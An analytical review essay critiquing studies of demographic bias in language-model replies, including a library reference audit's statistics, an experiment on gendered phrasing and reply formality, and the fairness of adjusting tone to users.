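| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 to 1.9* | 2.0 to 5.0* | 10.1 to 11.1* |
| Ministral 8B | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.4 | 4.6 to 7.0* |
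| Gemma-2 9B | −0.3 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 6.3 to 13.9* |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 to −0.2 | 0.0 to 0.7 | 12.1 to 13.0* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 to 2.3 | −0.4 to 0.7 | 33.0 to 37.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.3 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.9 | 17.6 to 25.4* |

The best classifier identified the user's role from 54.4% of Claude's replies, more than three times the rate expected from guessing. For race, the only significant result was an accuracy of 18.6% on Llama's replies, or 465 correct guesses out of 2,500, compared with about 417 expected by chance.

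### "Dear" and the figure of 2,700

Llama wrote "dear" more often to women than to men, by 17.8 percentage points. This is the audit's most secure finding about a particular word, because the gap is about nine standard errors and would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests.

Wang and colleagues also make the gap sound far larger than it is by writing that a message containing "dear" is roughly 2,700 times more likely to have gone to a woman. The word went to 66.2% of women and 48.4% of men. The odds of receiving it were therefore 1.96 for women and 0.94 for men, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. Someone who guessed that the user was a woman whenever a reply contained "dear" would be right 58% of the time.

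The larger figure comes from the regression, where "dear" has a coefficient of −7.91, and exp(7.91) is about 2,700. This is the factor by which the odds change when the word's TF-IDF weight rises by 1. Software that calculates these weights normally rescales them so that their squares add up to 1 within each reply. On that scale, "dear" could have a weight of 1 only in a reply that contained no other word on the list. For a weight of *w*, the odds ratio is exp(7.91*w*), which equals 2.1 when *w* is about 0.09.

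*Responsible Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), the first version of the follow-up, repeated the figure of 2,700. The revised version, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, gives a coefficient of −5.96 and states the odds ratio per unit of weight. That coefficient implies a ratio of about 390, although the percentages of replies with "dear" hardly changed. Because the ratio fell by a factor of seven between analyses of what appear to be the same replies, it is not a useful measure of how differently Llama treated women and men.

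The choice of units also weakens the filter for important words. At a weight of 0.09, a coefficient of 0.69 changes the odds by about 7%, so a word can pass the filter without coming close to doubling or halving the odds.

### What the classifiers missed

All three classifiers were less accurate at guessing the user's sex (55.0%, 52.0% and 52.3%) than the simple rule based on "dear", which is right 58.9% of the time. They probably lost accuracy by fitting chance patterns in the other 119 words. Only the first classifier's result was statistically significant, so the other two failed to establish a difference that is obvious from a simple count.

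The protocol examines individual words only after a classifier has succeeded, so any of the other five models could have a smaller gap in greetings and still pass the first phase. The auditors would then have no reason to look at its greetings. Comparing the share of replies to women and to men that contain each word would be simpler and more sensitive. With 1,250 replies per group and a correction for 120 words, that test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9 percentage points in a word that appears in half the replies.

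The follow-up also tested Llama on public library questions, asking how to sign and return a form, upload a résumé and recover an email password. The classifiers scored only 0.3 to 1.2 points above chance on sex, and no word passed the filter. The gap may have closed because the questions were different, or the classifiers may have missed it again in replies that were two-thirds longer. Percentages for "dear" would distinguish these explanations.

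In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues describe Llama's more frequent use of "Dear" with women as minor evidence of "stereotypical bias against women". It is doubtful that the bias is against women, because the paper defines "Dear" as a marker of formal, professional address. Wang and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations, neither of which the audit tested. The training text may contain more letters that begin with "Dear" and a woman's name, or the people who rated Llama's replies during training may have expected more politeness towards women.

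### How much does the null result on race show?

A difference in one word adds very little to the accuracy of a classifier choosing among six groups. Suppose the racial group that gets "dear" most often gets it *g* percentage points more often than the group that gets it least. The best strategy is to guess the first group when the word appears and the second when it doesn't, which is *g*/6 points more accurate than guessing at random. A racial gap as large as Llama's gap between women and men would therefore add at most 3.0 points. The 6.2-point gap in cordiality that economists found in American local offices would add about 1 point.

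The t-test on the five cross-validation accuracies required much more than that. Wang and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for race typically extend 2.3 points either side of the estimate. With that much spread, accuracy must be more than 5 points above chance to meet their significance threshold of 0.0028. So the test would probably have missed a racial gap of either size in greetings, even if every surname had correctly identified the user's race.

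The one significant result on race probably should not have counted as significant. Its published interval runs from 17.59% to 19.61%. If Wang and colleagues calculated it in the usual way for five values, from the t-distribution, the p-value is about 0.006, more than twice the threshold. If they used the normal distribution instead, a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

The threshold is also inconsistent with their description. They count 36 comparisons for each attribute (six models, three classifiers and two sets of words) but divide 0.05 by 18, which gives 0.0028, instead of by 36, which gives 0.0014. If the intervals for the published accuracies are t-based, they imply p-values of at most 0.0075 for all the results with asterisks and at least 0.02 for all the rest. The asterisks therefore fit a threshold between those two values, which is looser than either 0.0028 or 0.0014.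 The released code should show which test produced the asterisks.

Correcting this would remove the asterisk from only one other result, the neural network's accuracy on role for Gemma-2, and the other two classifiers clearly detected role in Gemma-2's replies. Llama's result for sex has a p-value of about 0.0006 and passes both thresholds.

The follow-up gives another reason to discount the result on race. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed Llama's university replies in 2026, the same type of classifier scored only 0.53 points above chance, which was not significant. If these are the same replies, as seems likely, the original result depended on details of the analysis.

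Some larger margins are not marked as significant. In the 2025 paper, one classifier scored 2.3 points above chance on race for Claude. In the follow-up, XGBoost scored 3.1 points above chance for Ministral's replies to public library users, the largest margin for race in either paper. That is 494 correct guesses where chance would give about 417, or four standard errors if the guesses are independent. This figure overstates the evidence, because the guesses are not independent and this is the most extreme of 36 results. Still, the t-test is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A permutation test would show how often chance produces a margin this large.

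In both papers, Wang and colleagues contrast the models' neutrality with the "substantial disparities" that earlier audits found among human librarians. This contrast is hard to justify because the enlarged 2008 study and the 2023 study of 505 libraries both found broadly equal service. The studies of librarians also measured things such as response time and completeness, which a classifier of word weights doesn't capture. The results don't show that replacing librarians with one of these models would make a library treat its users more equally.

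### Which words changed with the user's role

Wang and colleagues interpreted the effect of role by comparing replies to each role with replies to undergraduates. Ten words were significant in at least two models. None of the ten names a role, which suggests that the classifiers weren't just recognising replies that repeated the tag. However, the ten exclude words that were significant in only one model, and a role name could be among those. The table shows the average coefficients for four of the ten. A positive coefficient means the word was more typical of replies to that role than of replies to undergraduates, after allowing for the other words.

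| Word | Graduate students | Faculty | Staff | Alumni | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dear" | +6.0 | −9.2 | −30.2 | −17.7 | −31.3 |
| "regards" | −10.2 | +14.5 | +20.3 | +8.7 | +5.9 |
| "thank" | +17.1 | +10.7 | +20.5 | +10.6 | +6.8 |
| "research" | +7.2 | +11.7 | not listed | +2.2 | +8.6 |

These coefficients have the same problem as the figure of 2,700. Taken literally, −31.3 would mean that "dear" divides the odds of an outside user by 39 trillion. The signs are informative, but the sizes can't be compared between words or models because typical weights differ.

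Wang and colleagues interpret these averages as a coherent strategy in which the models reserve "dear" for graduate students, close with "regards" when writing to people of higher status, thank people with some standing in the institution, and talk about research to those likely to do it. They draw on communication accommodation theory, which holds that people adjust their language to manage social distance from the person they address. For example, a librarian might write informally to a student and more formally to a professor.

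The averages hide large disagreements between models. Here are the separate coefficients for "dear":

| Model | Graduate students | Faculty | Staff | Alumni | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | −11.1 | −17.0 | −20.8 | −12.7 | −21.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | +2.1 | −4.0 | −5.7 | −4.0 | −12.4 |
| GPT-4o | +53.6 | +44.9 | −28.7 | +9.4 | −35.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none listed | −9.0 | −43.8 | −25.8 | −34.4 |
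| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −15.2 | −60.9 | −51.8 | −55.5 | −52.4 |

Ministral is missing from the table because its use of "dear" did not vary significantly with role. The positive average for graduate students comes almost entirely from GPT-4o. The other three coefficients in that column average −8.1, so language models do not generally reserve "dear" for graduate students. GPT-4o also used the word more with faculty than with undergraduates, while Gemini used it much less with faculty.

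The average for "thank" covers only three models. Llama and Gemini used the word less with undergraduates than with any other role, and Ministral used it more. Wang and colleagues say the other three models used it uniformly, but finding no significant differences does not establish that. They give no figures for each model's use of "regards", so one or two models could account for that pattern as well.

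Two patterns are better supported. Five of the six models used "dear" less with staff and outside users than with undergraduates, and all six used "research" more with faculty, graduate students and outside users. But the claim that commercial models adapt more strongly than open ones depends on Claude and Gemini, since classifiers detected the user's role about as well in Gemma-2's replies as in GPT-4o's.

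### Does "regards" replace "dear"?

Wang and colleagues describe the two words as complementary, with a formal closing taking the place of a formal opening. The regression can't establish this. Each coefficient describes the effect of a word when the other words stay the same, and "dear" and "regards" tend to occur together because both belong to the conventional format of a letter. In this invented example, an auditor has 100 replies to undergraduates and 100 to staff:

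| Replies containing | Undergraduates | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| both words | 55 | 44 |
| only "dear" | 20 | 8 |
| only "regards" | 5 | 16 |
| neither word | 20 | 32 |

Undergraduates and staff each get 60 replies containing "regards". But among replies with "dear", 73% of those to undergraduates and 85% of those to staff also contain "regards", and among replies without "dear", 20% and 33% do. The odds are twice as high for staff in both cases, so a regression that includes both words gives "regards" a positive coefficient for staff. Staff get fewer formal openings than undergraduates and no more formal closings, but an auditor might conclude from the coefficient that the model compensates staff for the missing "Dear" with a formal closing.

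In the real replies, one word may actually be replacing the other. Counting how often each role received each word would show whether it is. Wang and colleagues published such percentages for "dear" by sex, which were much more informative than the coefficient.

### Is it a professional norm?

In setting out their theory, Wang and colleagues wrote that librarians typically use more formal language with faculty and external users, and they gave "Dear" as an example of formality. But on average, the models used "dear" less with both groups than with undergraduates. To explain this "apparent paradox", Wang and colleagues propose that too much formality can create distance, and that leaving out "dear" avoids seeming overfamiliar with people of higher status or from outside the institution. With that addition, the theory could explain more "dear" as respect and less as tact, so the data don't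 support it over other explanations, such as habits that each model picked up in training.

Their explanation of "librarian" has a similar weakness. They suggest that models use the word with outside users (+4.3) and alumni (+2.5) to establish credibility with people who know the library less well, but the highest coefficient is for faculty (+7.6), who presumably know it well. They also infer from the word "census" that faculty, graduate students and outside users got slightly more detailed answers about population. The audit did not measure detail, and a reply can mention the census without giving any figures.

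An auditor can't show that the models follow a professional norm without knowing what the norm is. The auditor could compare the models' greetings and closings with those in real librarians' replies to the same six roles, or ask users in each role how the replies come across. Wang and colleagues did neither, and in their discussion they concede that staff, alumni and outside users might find the replies less respectful or welcoming because "Dear" appears less often. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that the differences reflect "professional norms rather than discriminatory treatment". Even if the norm were established, the adjustment could still be unfair.

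### Did the models care more about role, or just see it more clearly?

The emails stated the user's role but only hinted at race, which could explain why role had a large effect and race had almost none.

Sex provides a fairer comparison, because most first names indicate it almost as clearly as the tag indicates role. In five of the six models, the wording of the replies differed little by sex but clearly by role, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Another possible explanation is that a line reading "User type: Faculty" looks like information the model should use, while a signature does not. This fits the comparison of cues by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in which stated labels produced significant differences far more often than names did.

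The margins for sex and role are also on different scales, because a classifier can gain at most 50 points over chance with two groups (sex) and 83.3 with six (role). For Claude, the best classifier achieved 45% of the possible gain on role and about 1% on sex, so the difference remains large after adjusting for scale. For Llama, it achieved 13% on role and 10% on sex, and the simple rule based on "dear" achieves 18% on sex. Llama's response to sex, which Wang and colleagues call minor, may therefore be about as large as its response to role, which they call systematic.

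An auditor could test the influence of the cue by presenting the attributes in the same form. One version of the emails could state sex and race in the same bracketed line as role, as if the user had filled in a contact form. Another could replace the tag with a job title in the signature, such as "Lecturer in History". If role still had much more effect than race in both versions, the strength of the cue would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

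### Publication and later use

The bibliography dblp lists the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues only as a preprint. The follow-up, which its authors describe as a chapter, seems to be the only study so far to repeat the audit. It is not an independent replication, because it shares two authors with the original, and it tested the same three open models from 2024 and no newer ones.

Wang and colleagues recommend that libraries run the protocol regularly, as a "unit test" for services based on language models. It costs little to run and needs no access to a model's weights, so a library could apply it to whatever model it uses now. But a service could pass this test while greeting one racial group with "Dear" much more often than another. A library would learn more by also comparing how often each group receives each greeting, closing and word of thanks. For the original six models, that comparison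 may not require new replies, since Wang and colleagues released their data and code.

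## Does a user's phrasing change the formality of a reply more than a name does?

The library audits changed users' names and kept their writing style the same. In August 2026, Van Koevering and Field published an experiment that also varied the style, by having requests rewritten in phrasing more common among women and in phrasing more common among men. They concluded that phrasing has large effects on models' replies while names have none. The phrasing clearly changed GPT-4's replies, but the average differences were modest, the two versions of a request were often for different things, and the published results for names don't include formality.

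### Writing one request in two styles

The experiment used 427 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once in a style associated with women and once in a style associated with men. The women-associated version had more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words such as "we" and "our". The men-associated version was more direct. For example, the men-associated version of one request begins "Write a cover letter", and the women-associated version begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter".

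Three people compared 60 of the rewrites with the original requests, and the majority judged that 57 kept at least broadly the same task. They did not compare the two rewrites of each request with each other, so this check doesn't show that the two had the same task.

Raters also scored how realistic the prompts seemed on a five-point scale. Real prompts averaged 4.37 and rewritten ones 3.84. Among the rewritten prompts, the men-associated versions averaged 4.33 and the women-associated versions 3.35. The women-associated email requests contained nine hedges on average, compared with about three in the men-associated ones. Van Koevering and Field found hedges in only about 5% of full-sentence prompts in WildChat, and tag questions in fewer than 1%. GPT-4 may therefore have been reacting partly to the unnatural style of the women-associated prompts.

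The rewriting instructions also asked for more pronouns in the women-associated version, including "she" and "her", so some of these prompts signalled sex outright. In a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter, for example, GPT-4 added "her passion", although the original did not give the instructor's sex.

### How much the replies changed

The appendix gives average F-measures for GPT-4's replies:

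| Document | Women-associated phrasing | Men-associated phrasing | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 | 63.1 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 | 1.3 | 0.239 |

In the main text, Van Koevering and Field report a significant difference for all three documents, with a p-value of 0.033 for resignation letters. The p-value in the appendix probably comes from a different test. The paper describes paired t-tests, but the appendix uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the pairing and so tends to be less sensitive here.

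The Mann–Whitney p-values can be converted into an effect size. If one job application of each kind were picked at random, the one from the men-associated prompt would be more formal about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if phrasing made no difference. The figure for resignation letters is also about 59%, but the evidence there is weaker because there were only 27 pairs.

These formality scores cover only GPT-4, although the abstract describes less formal replies "across three document types and four models". The results for the other three models (Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model) concern length and complexity. Their replies to women-associated phrasing were generally easier to read, though this varied by model and was weakest for resignation letters. GPT-4's emails, however, used a more varied vocabulary in reply to women-associated prompts, which Van Koevering and Field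 treat as a sign of sophistication.

The politeness of the replies did not differ significantly in any type of document, although the women-associated prompts scored 7 to 60 times higher for politeness. Van Koevering and Field suggest that GPT-4 adjusts its politeness to the type of document, not to the user's style. In another of their analyses, however, politer prompts got slightly politer emails and job applications. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only 3.4% of the variation in the replies' politeness.

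### Names and phrasing side by side

In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as [name]" to each prompt, using the ten most common women's names and ten most common men's names in the 1990 US census. The table shows the average for women's names minus the average for men's names, calculated from their results. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| | Email, by phrasing | Email, by name | Job application, by phrasing | Job application, by name |
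|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | −10.9 | −8.4 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | +1.7* | −1.0 | +3.6* | +0.2 |
| School grade level | −0.3* | 0.0 | −0.4* | +0.1 |

Phrasing affected reading level more than names did, but by less than half a school grade. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as "so surprised by how different the responses were". Individual replies may have differed strikingly, but the average differences were small. Names affected email length nearly as much as phrasing did, and neither effect was significant.

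The published results for names don't include an F-measure. It is reasonable to guess that names had little effect on formality, since they had little effect on reading level, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The instruction to sign off with a name is also a weak cue to the user's identity, because a model could treat it as a detail of the document. These measures would also miss some effects of names that other audits have found. For example, Llama-3.1 8B wrote "Dear" more often to women in the library audit, which would hardly change the reading level of its replies.

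### "Let's compose an email together"

In the paper's example of the mid-year review, the men-associated prompt begins "Compose an email", and the women-associated one begins "Let's compose an email together". The second is a request to collaborate, which may be why only the reply to it had a preamble addressed to the user. In another pair, the women-associated prompt is a request for guidance on writing to a professor, while the men-associated prompt states the problem.

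The formality score covered the whole reply, including any remarks to the user. The 31-word preamble in the example has an F-measure of about 47, counted by hand with contractions split into two words. In a 200-word reply whose draft scores 63, such a preamble would lower the overall score to about 60.5. If every reply to a women-associated email request had one and no reply to a men-associated request did, preambles would account for about 2.5 points of the 2.9-point gap without any difference in the emails.

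The true share is unknown because Van Koevering and Field don't report how often GPT-4 added a preamble. Scoring the drafts without the preambles would show whether GPT-4 wrote less formal documents. A user would normally delete the preamble before sending the email, so only a difference in the draft could affect how colleagues see the sender.

In a small test of how the replies come across, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs and judged which reply's author seemed more competent, senior, intelligent and powerful. On competence, it chose the reply to the men-associated prompt 25 times and the other reply 11 times, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. On intelligence, the figures were 28, 13 and 64. These two results have p-values of about 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four questions. The test included no emails, which had the largest gap in formality.

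Van Koevering described this test's result more strongly in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), saying that the model chose the output for men-associated prompts "most of the time". This is true only when ties are excluded.

### Was GPT-4 copying the user's style?

Mirroring, a form of accommodation, is the tendency to copy the style of the text one is answering. It could explain the results even if GPT-4 does not associate the phrasing with women.

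Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured mirroring in WildChat, whose conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each class of words, such as pronouns or articles, the measure is:

mirroring = P(reply contains the class, given that the user's message does) − P(reply contains the class)

The average mirroring score over nine word classes was 0.068 for the models and 0.035 for their users, so the models mirrored about twice as much. The score for personal pronouns was 0.086, meaning that replies were 8.6 percentage points more likely than usual to contain one when the user's message did. The models also mirrored articles, prepositions and adverbs, all of which affect the F-measure. Some of this mirroring may reflect a shared topic, since a request for a letter about the user's own job and the letter itself will both contain "I".

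Van Koevering and Field tested whether replies mirror the formality of their prompts by using prompt formality to predict reply formality. According to their appendix, prompt formality explained 8.1% of the variation in emails (the main text gives 3.7%), 2.9% in job applications and 3.6% in resignation letters. They conclude that simple mirroring can't account for the differences, because prompt formality predicted reply formality so poorly even though the two sets of prompts were 15 points apart in formality.

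This conclusion doesn't follow, because mirroring can explain the entire gap even when the percentage is low. Suppose GPT-4 reproduces a fifth of any difference in formality between prompts and is otherwise unaffected by phrasing. Prompts that are 15 points apart will then get replies that are 3 points apart on average, close to the real gap of 2.9 for emails. If prompts within each version vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and replies vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 8, prompt formality will explain only about 7% of the variation in replies, even though mirroring causes the whole gap.

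The same confusion affects a figure in Dunham's article, where Van Koevering says that mirroring accounted for "a third or less". The highest figure in the paper is 34%, for the number of different words in job applications, but this is a share of the variation among all replies, not of the gap between the two versions. A better test would put both the version and the prompt's formality in one regression and check whether the version still mattered, though version and formality may be too closely related to separate their effects.

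Van Koevering and Field make a better case against one narrow kind of mirroring, in which the model simply repeats the user's hedges and "we"s. Some of these words did carry over. Emails for women-associated prompts contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 for men-associated prompts, and job applications contained 1.2 collective words, compared with 0.6. But in documents of 200 to 300 words, these extra words would lower the F-measure by only about 0.3 points. Simple copying also doesn't explain why longer prompts got shorter replies.

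### Does the model treat phrasing as a sign of sex?

Van Koevering and Field examined how Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, represents phrasing and names. They trained linear probes on its internal activity to predict which version of the prompt the model was processing and whether the sign-off name was a woman's or a man's. Both probes were most accurate at layer 5, reaching 98.8% for phrasing and 71.7% for names.

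In the abstract, they interpret this as evidence that names and phrasing share a "representational space", which suggests common mechanisms. But a layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information, and in their results section they conclude that names and phrasing are largely separate within it. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to train a probe on women's and men's names and then apply it to prompts without names. If the probe labelled women-associated phrasing as female, that would suggest the model links the two.

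The two accuracies are also hard to compare because the probes used activity averaged over the whole prompt, and phrasing affects much of the prompt while a name is usually one word. A probe can also identify the phrasing from hedges alone, even if the model doesn't associate hedges with women. At layer 0, the probes did no better than guessing, which looks like an error. That layer represents each word separately, and the vocabulary alone should easily distinguish the two versions.

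Van Koevering and Field also replaced the activity at one layer with the activity from the other version of the prompt, a method called activation patching. Patching the early layers changed the model's next-word predictions most. However, replacing early activity is much like replacing the prompt, so it would probably have a large effect whatever the difference between the prompts.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), stereotyped content led every model tested to make assumptions about users' gender, even when these contradicted what the users had said about themselves. A model could therefore plausibly infer gender from hedges too, but the finding doesn't show that GPT-4 did so here.

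### When men write this way too

If GPT-4 responds to the phrasing itself, a man who hedges gets the same treatment as a woman who hedges. Field accepts this in Dunham's article, saying that the effect could reach "anyone who uses this kind of language". Whether women as a group get less formal replies then depends on how much more often they write this way:

average gap = (women's rate − men's rate) × effect of the phrasing

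If women use the full women-associated style in 7% of their email requests and men use it in 3.5%, an effect of 2.9 points would produce an average gap between women and men of only 0.1 points. The few people who always write this way would still get the whole 2.9-point effect.

Real differences in style between women and men tend to be small. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a study of language on Facebook, compared how often each sex used 1,281 topics (clusters of related words). The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations, and only five topics differed by 0.5 or more. The direction of a difference can also depend on the setting. Van Koevering and Field describe "I" and "my" as more typical of men, though their instructions to GPT-4 asked for more "I" in the women-associated version. *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings*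 cites studies of television interviews and personal ads in which women used "I" more.

Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected programming prompts from real women and men for *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*. The 13 women used more personal pronouns and hedges than the 15 men. But a classifier trained on these prompts identified the sex of people in a second study with only about 62% accuracy, and always guessing "man" would have been right 58% of the time. The rewritten prompts in Van Koevering and Field's experiment were far easier to tell apart. Janzen and colleagues also gave some of the real prompts to seven models, including versions of ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found no difference in code quality by the user's sex or between direct and indirect requests.

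In Janzen and colleagues' second study, 59 people used a model of their choice to solve programming tasks. Women's and men's solutions passed the tests at similar rates, but when other models reviewed the code, they approved 70.6% of women's submissions and 62.9% of men's (p ≈ 0.008). Janzen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of women. The published review prompt contains the code but nothing about its author, so the reviewers could have responded only to the code. The p-value was also calculated as if all 1,067 reviews were independent, but they were 11 reviews of each of 97 submissions, so the evidence for any difference is weaker than it appears.

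Their third study used invented prompts and has the same problem as "Let's compose an email together". The female-coded prompt asked for brief comments and used adjectives such as "maintainable" and "well-documented", while the male-coded one asked only for code and used adjectives such as "streamlined". The female-coded prompts produced longer code that scored higher on maintainability, but the pass rates hardly differed. The models may simply have done what each prompt asked.

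A cleaner experiment would change one feature at a time and keep the request fixed. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) takes this approach to hedging, using versions of a text meant to differ in hedges but not in meaning. For emails, an auditor could begin every prompt with "Write an email" and put the hedges in the background information, so that no version is phrased as an invitation to collaborate.

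A new study would also need newer models. The four that Van Koevering and Field tested date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers had replaced all of them by the time the paper appeared. Mirroring may have changed, because it depends on how developers train a model. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions generally mirrored a conversation's style less than models without that training. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested later GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that very polite and very rude prompts mostly produced similar accuracy, with differences of about two percentage points or less. Neither study measured formality, so it is unclear whether current models write less formal emails for people who hedge.

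## When is a difference in tone unfair treatment?

Llama-3.1 8B greeted women with "Dear" more often than men, and most models in the library audit used the word less often with staff and outside users than with undergraduates. Statistics can establish such differences, but whether they are unfair depends on whether everyone should get the same courtesy or a good reply should suit its reader.

### The same courtesy for everyone

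The American Library Association (ALA) takes the first view in its code of ethics, printed in *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)*. The code's first principle commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". ALA (2021) later added a ninth principle that affirms the dignity of every person and commits librarians to recognising and dismantling bias.

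There is a good case for this standard, because a model can be courteous to one user without being less courteous to another. Adjusting courtesy to each user also requires predicting what that person expects, and some predictions will be wrong. Users can't easily correct these mistakes, because they see only their own replies. If a library used Llama to answer 1,000 women and 1,000 men, about 178 more women than men would get a "Dear", but no individual user could tell from their own reply. Eloundou and colleagues point out that such biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user detects them.

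However, equal courtesy doesn't require equal wording. "Dear Professor Chen" and "Hi Sarah" may seem equally polite to the people who receive them. The *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2023* (2023) advise library staff to use each person's preferred style of communication but to avoid assumptions. A librarian who follows them can adapt to a preference that a user has expressed, but not to one guessed from a surname.

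### Adjusting to the person addressed

Wang and colleagues used communication accommodation theory, which concerns how people adjust their language to one another, to explain the differences between roles. *Language Communication and Intergroup Relations*, a book in honour of the social psychologist Howard Giles, traces the theory to his work in 1973, when most researchers dismissed such variation as noise. People converge when they become more like the other person and diverge when they emphasise the difference. A librarian who is asked "hey, quick question" converges by answering "Hi! Sure" and diverges by answering "Dear Madam".

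*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025), a review of the field, explains that people tend to converge when they want to reduce social distance and diverge when they want to increase it. Well-judged adjustments improve rapport and understanding. Speakers can also adjust too little (underaccommodation) or too much (overaccommodation), for instance by speaking slowly or using needlessly simple words. Some people address older adults in short sentences and with endearments. This may help a few listeners, but most people consider it inappropriate.

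The best argument for adjusting responses to the user is that the same text can help one reader more than another. The library audit included a question about a city's population in 1963. A first-year student may not know that the United States holds a census only every ten years, so any figure for 1963 is an estimate. A professor of demography knows this and may want only the source. The correct answer can even depend on the user's role, since many university libraries lend books to faculty for longer than to students.

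But the theory describes how people behave, not how they should. Giles and Gardikiotis note that speakers also adjust to how they expect others to speak and act, and those expectations can come from stereotypes. Under the theory, someone who speaks slowly to a foreign colleague with perfect English is also accommodating.

### Telling adjustment from stereotype

Four questions help to separate a useful adjustment from a stereotype:

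1. Does the attribute bear on the request? A user's role affects how long they can borrow a book, but not how the Tigers got their name.
2. Did the user disclose it for this purpose? Someone who writes "I'm new to research" is inviting a fuller explanation. Someone whose login adds "Outside user" to an email has not asked for a different greeting.
3. Does the substance change along with the tone? A warm reply that leaves out a useful source is worse than a cool one that includes it, and the warmth may make the omission harder to notice.
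4. Would the people addressed want it? They can judge this properly only if they see the reply that other users would get.

The table applies these questions to role, sex and race.

| Cue and adjustment | Relevant? | Disclosed for this? | Change in substance? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty tag; the reply gives faculty loan periods | Yes | Usually | Yes, correctly | Almost certainly |
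| Outside-user tag; the reply omits "Dear" | No | No | Not necessarily | Unknown |
| Woman's name; the reply is likelier to open with "Dear" | No | No | Not measured | Unknown |
| "I'm tracing my Black family's history"; the reply explains that the 1870 census was the first to name most formerly enslaved people | Yes | Yes | Yes, correctly | Almost certainly |
| Surname common among Black Americans; the reply is curter | No | No | Not necessarily | No |

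A user's role leaves a model the most room to adjust its reply. Both standards allow the different loan periods, but they may differ on the greeting. Someone defending the different greeting could argue that outside users find "Hello" just as courteous, but would need evidence from those users.

Sex and race justify far fewer differences in tone. A user's sex may determine whether "Ms." is correct, and it matters for some medical questions, but it gives no reason to write "Dear" more often. Being especially polite to women doesn't make the difference fair, because men then get less politeness for the same request. Race can matter when the user raises it, as in the family-history example. A model that infers race from a surname and changes its tone accordingly fails the tests of relevance and disclosure, even if the inference is correct.

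### Feedback on the same essay

A change in substance is usually more serious than a change in greeting. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested whether models would give different feedback on the same school essay when it was attributed to different kinds of students. The study used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a "face" on Mars was a natural landform.

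The researchers prompted each model to act as an English teacher and comment on the essay. They added one of twelve descriptions, such as "The student is female", or no description. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) commented on every essay, giving 2,400 sets of comments for each description. The comments addressed the student, who was not the user.

For each trait in the table, Tan and colleagues listed 20 words that distinguished the comments for students described as having that trait from a comparison set. The comparison comments were those for white students for race, male students for sex, high achievers for low achievement and motivated students for lack of motivation. For the other two traits, they were comments that models wrote without a description of the student. The last two columns show how much of the feedback these words made up, leaving out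 very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Stated trait | Used more | Used less | Share with no description | Change with the trait stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | "great", "powerful", "systemic" | "evidence", "claim", "unclear" | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
| Hispanic | "English", "vocabulary", "family" | "evidence", "reasoning", "counterargument" | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
| Asian | "culture", "respect", "academic" | "evidence", "claim", "unclear" | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
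| Female | "love", "wonderful", "empathy" | "specific", "explain", "data" | 6.1% | +0.6 points |
| English language learner | "spelling", "tense", "apostrophe" | "evidence", "argument", "counterargument" | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
| Learning disability | "great", "easier", "simpler" | "reasoning", "analysis", "argument" | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
| Low achievement | "spelling", "error", "unclear" | "potential", "exploring", "nuanced" | 10.6% | +2.4 points |
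| Unmotivated | "let's", "love", "interesting" | "clarity", "structure", "nuanced" | 5.8% | +4.3 points |

The tone and substance of the feedback changed together. Black students got more praise and fewer of the words that teachers use to criticise an argument. Comments for Hispanic students focused more on their English, even though the essays were the same. In one comment to a girl, GPT-3.5 suggested writing about how community service can benefit "girls like us".

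The differences by race and sex fail the test of relevance, because the essay itself showed whether the student needed help with grammar. English language learners are a harder case. A teacher might reasonably give them more help with verb tenses, but that doesn't justify giving them less help with their arguments. Tan and colleagues accept that adjusting feedback to the student isn't wrong in itself and may be better than ignoring students' needs. They want developers to make the teaching approach explicit so that schools can hold them to account for it.

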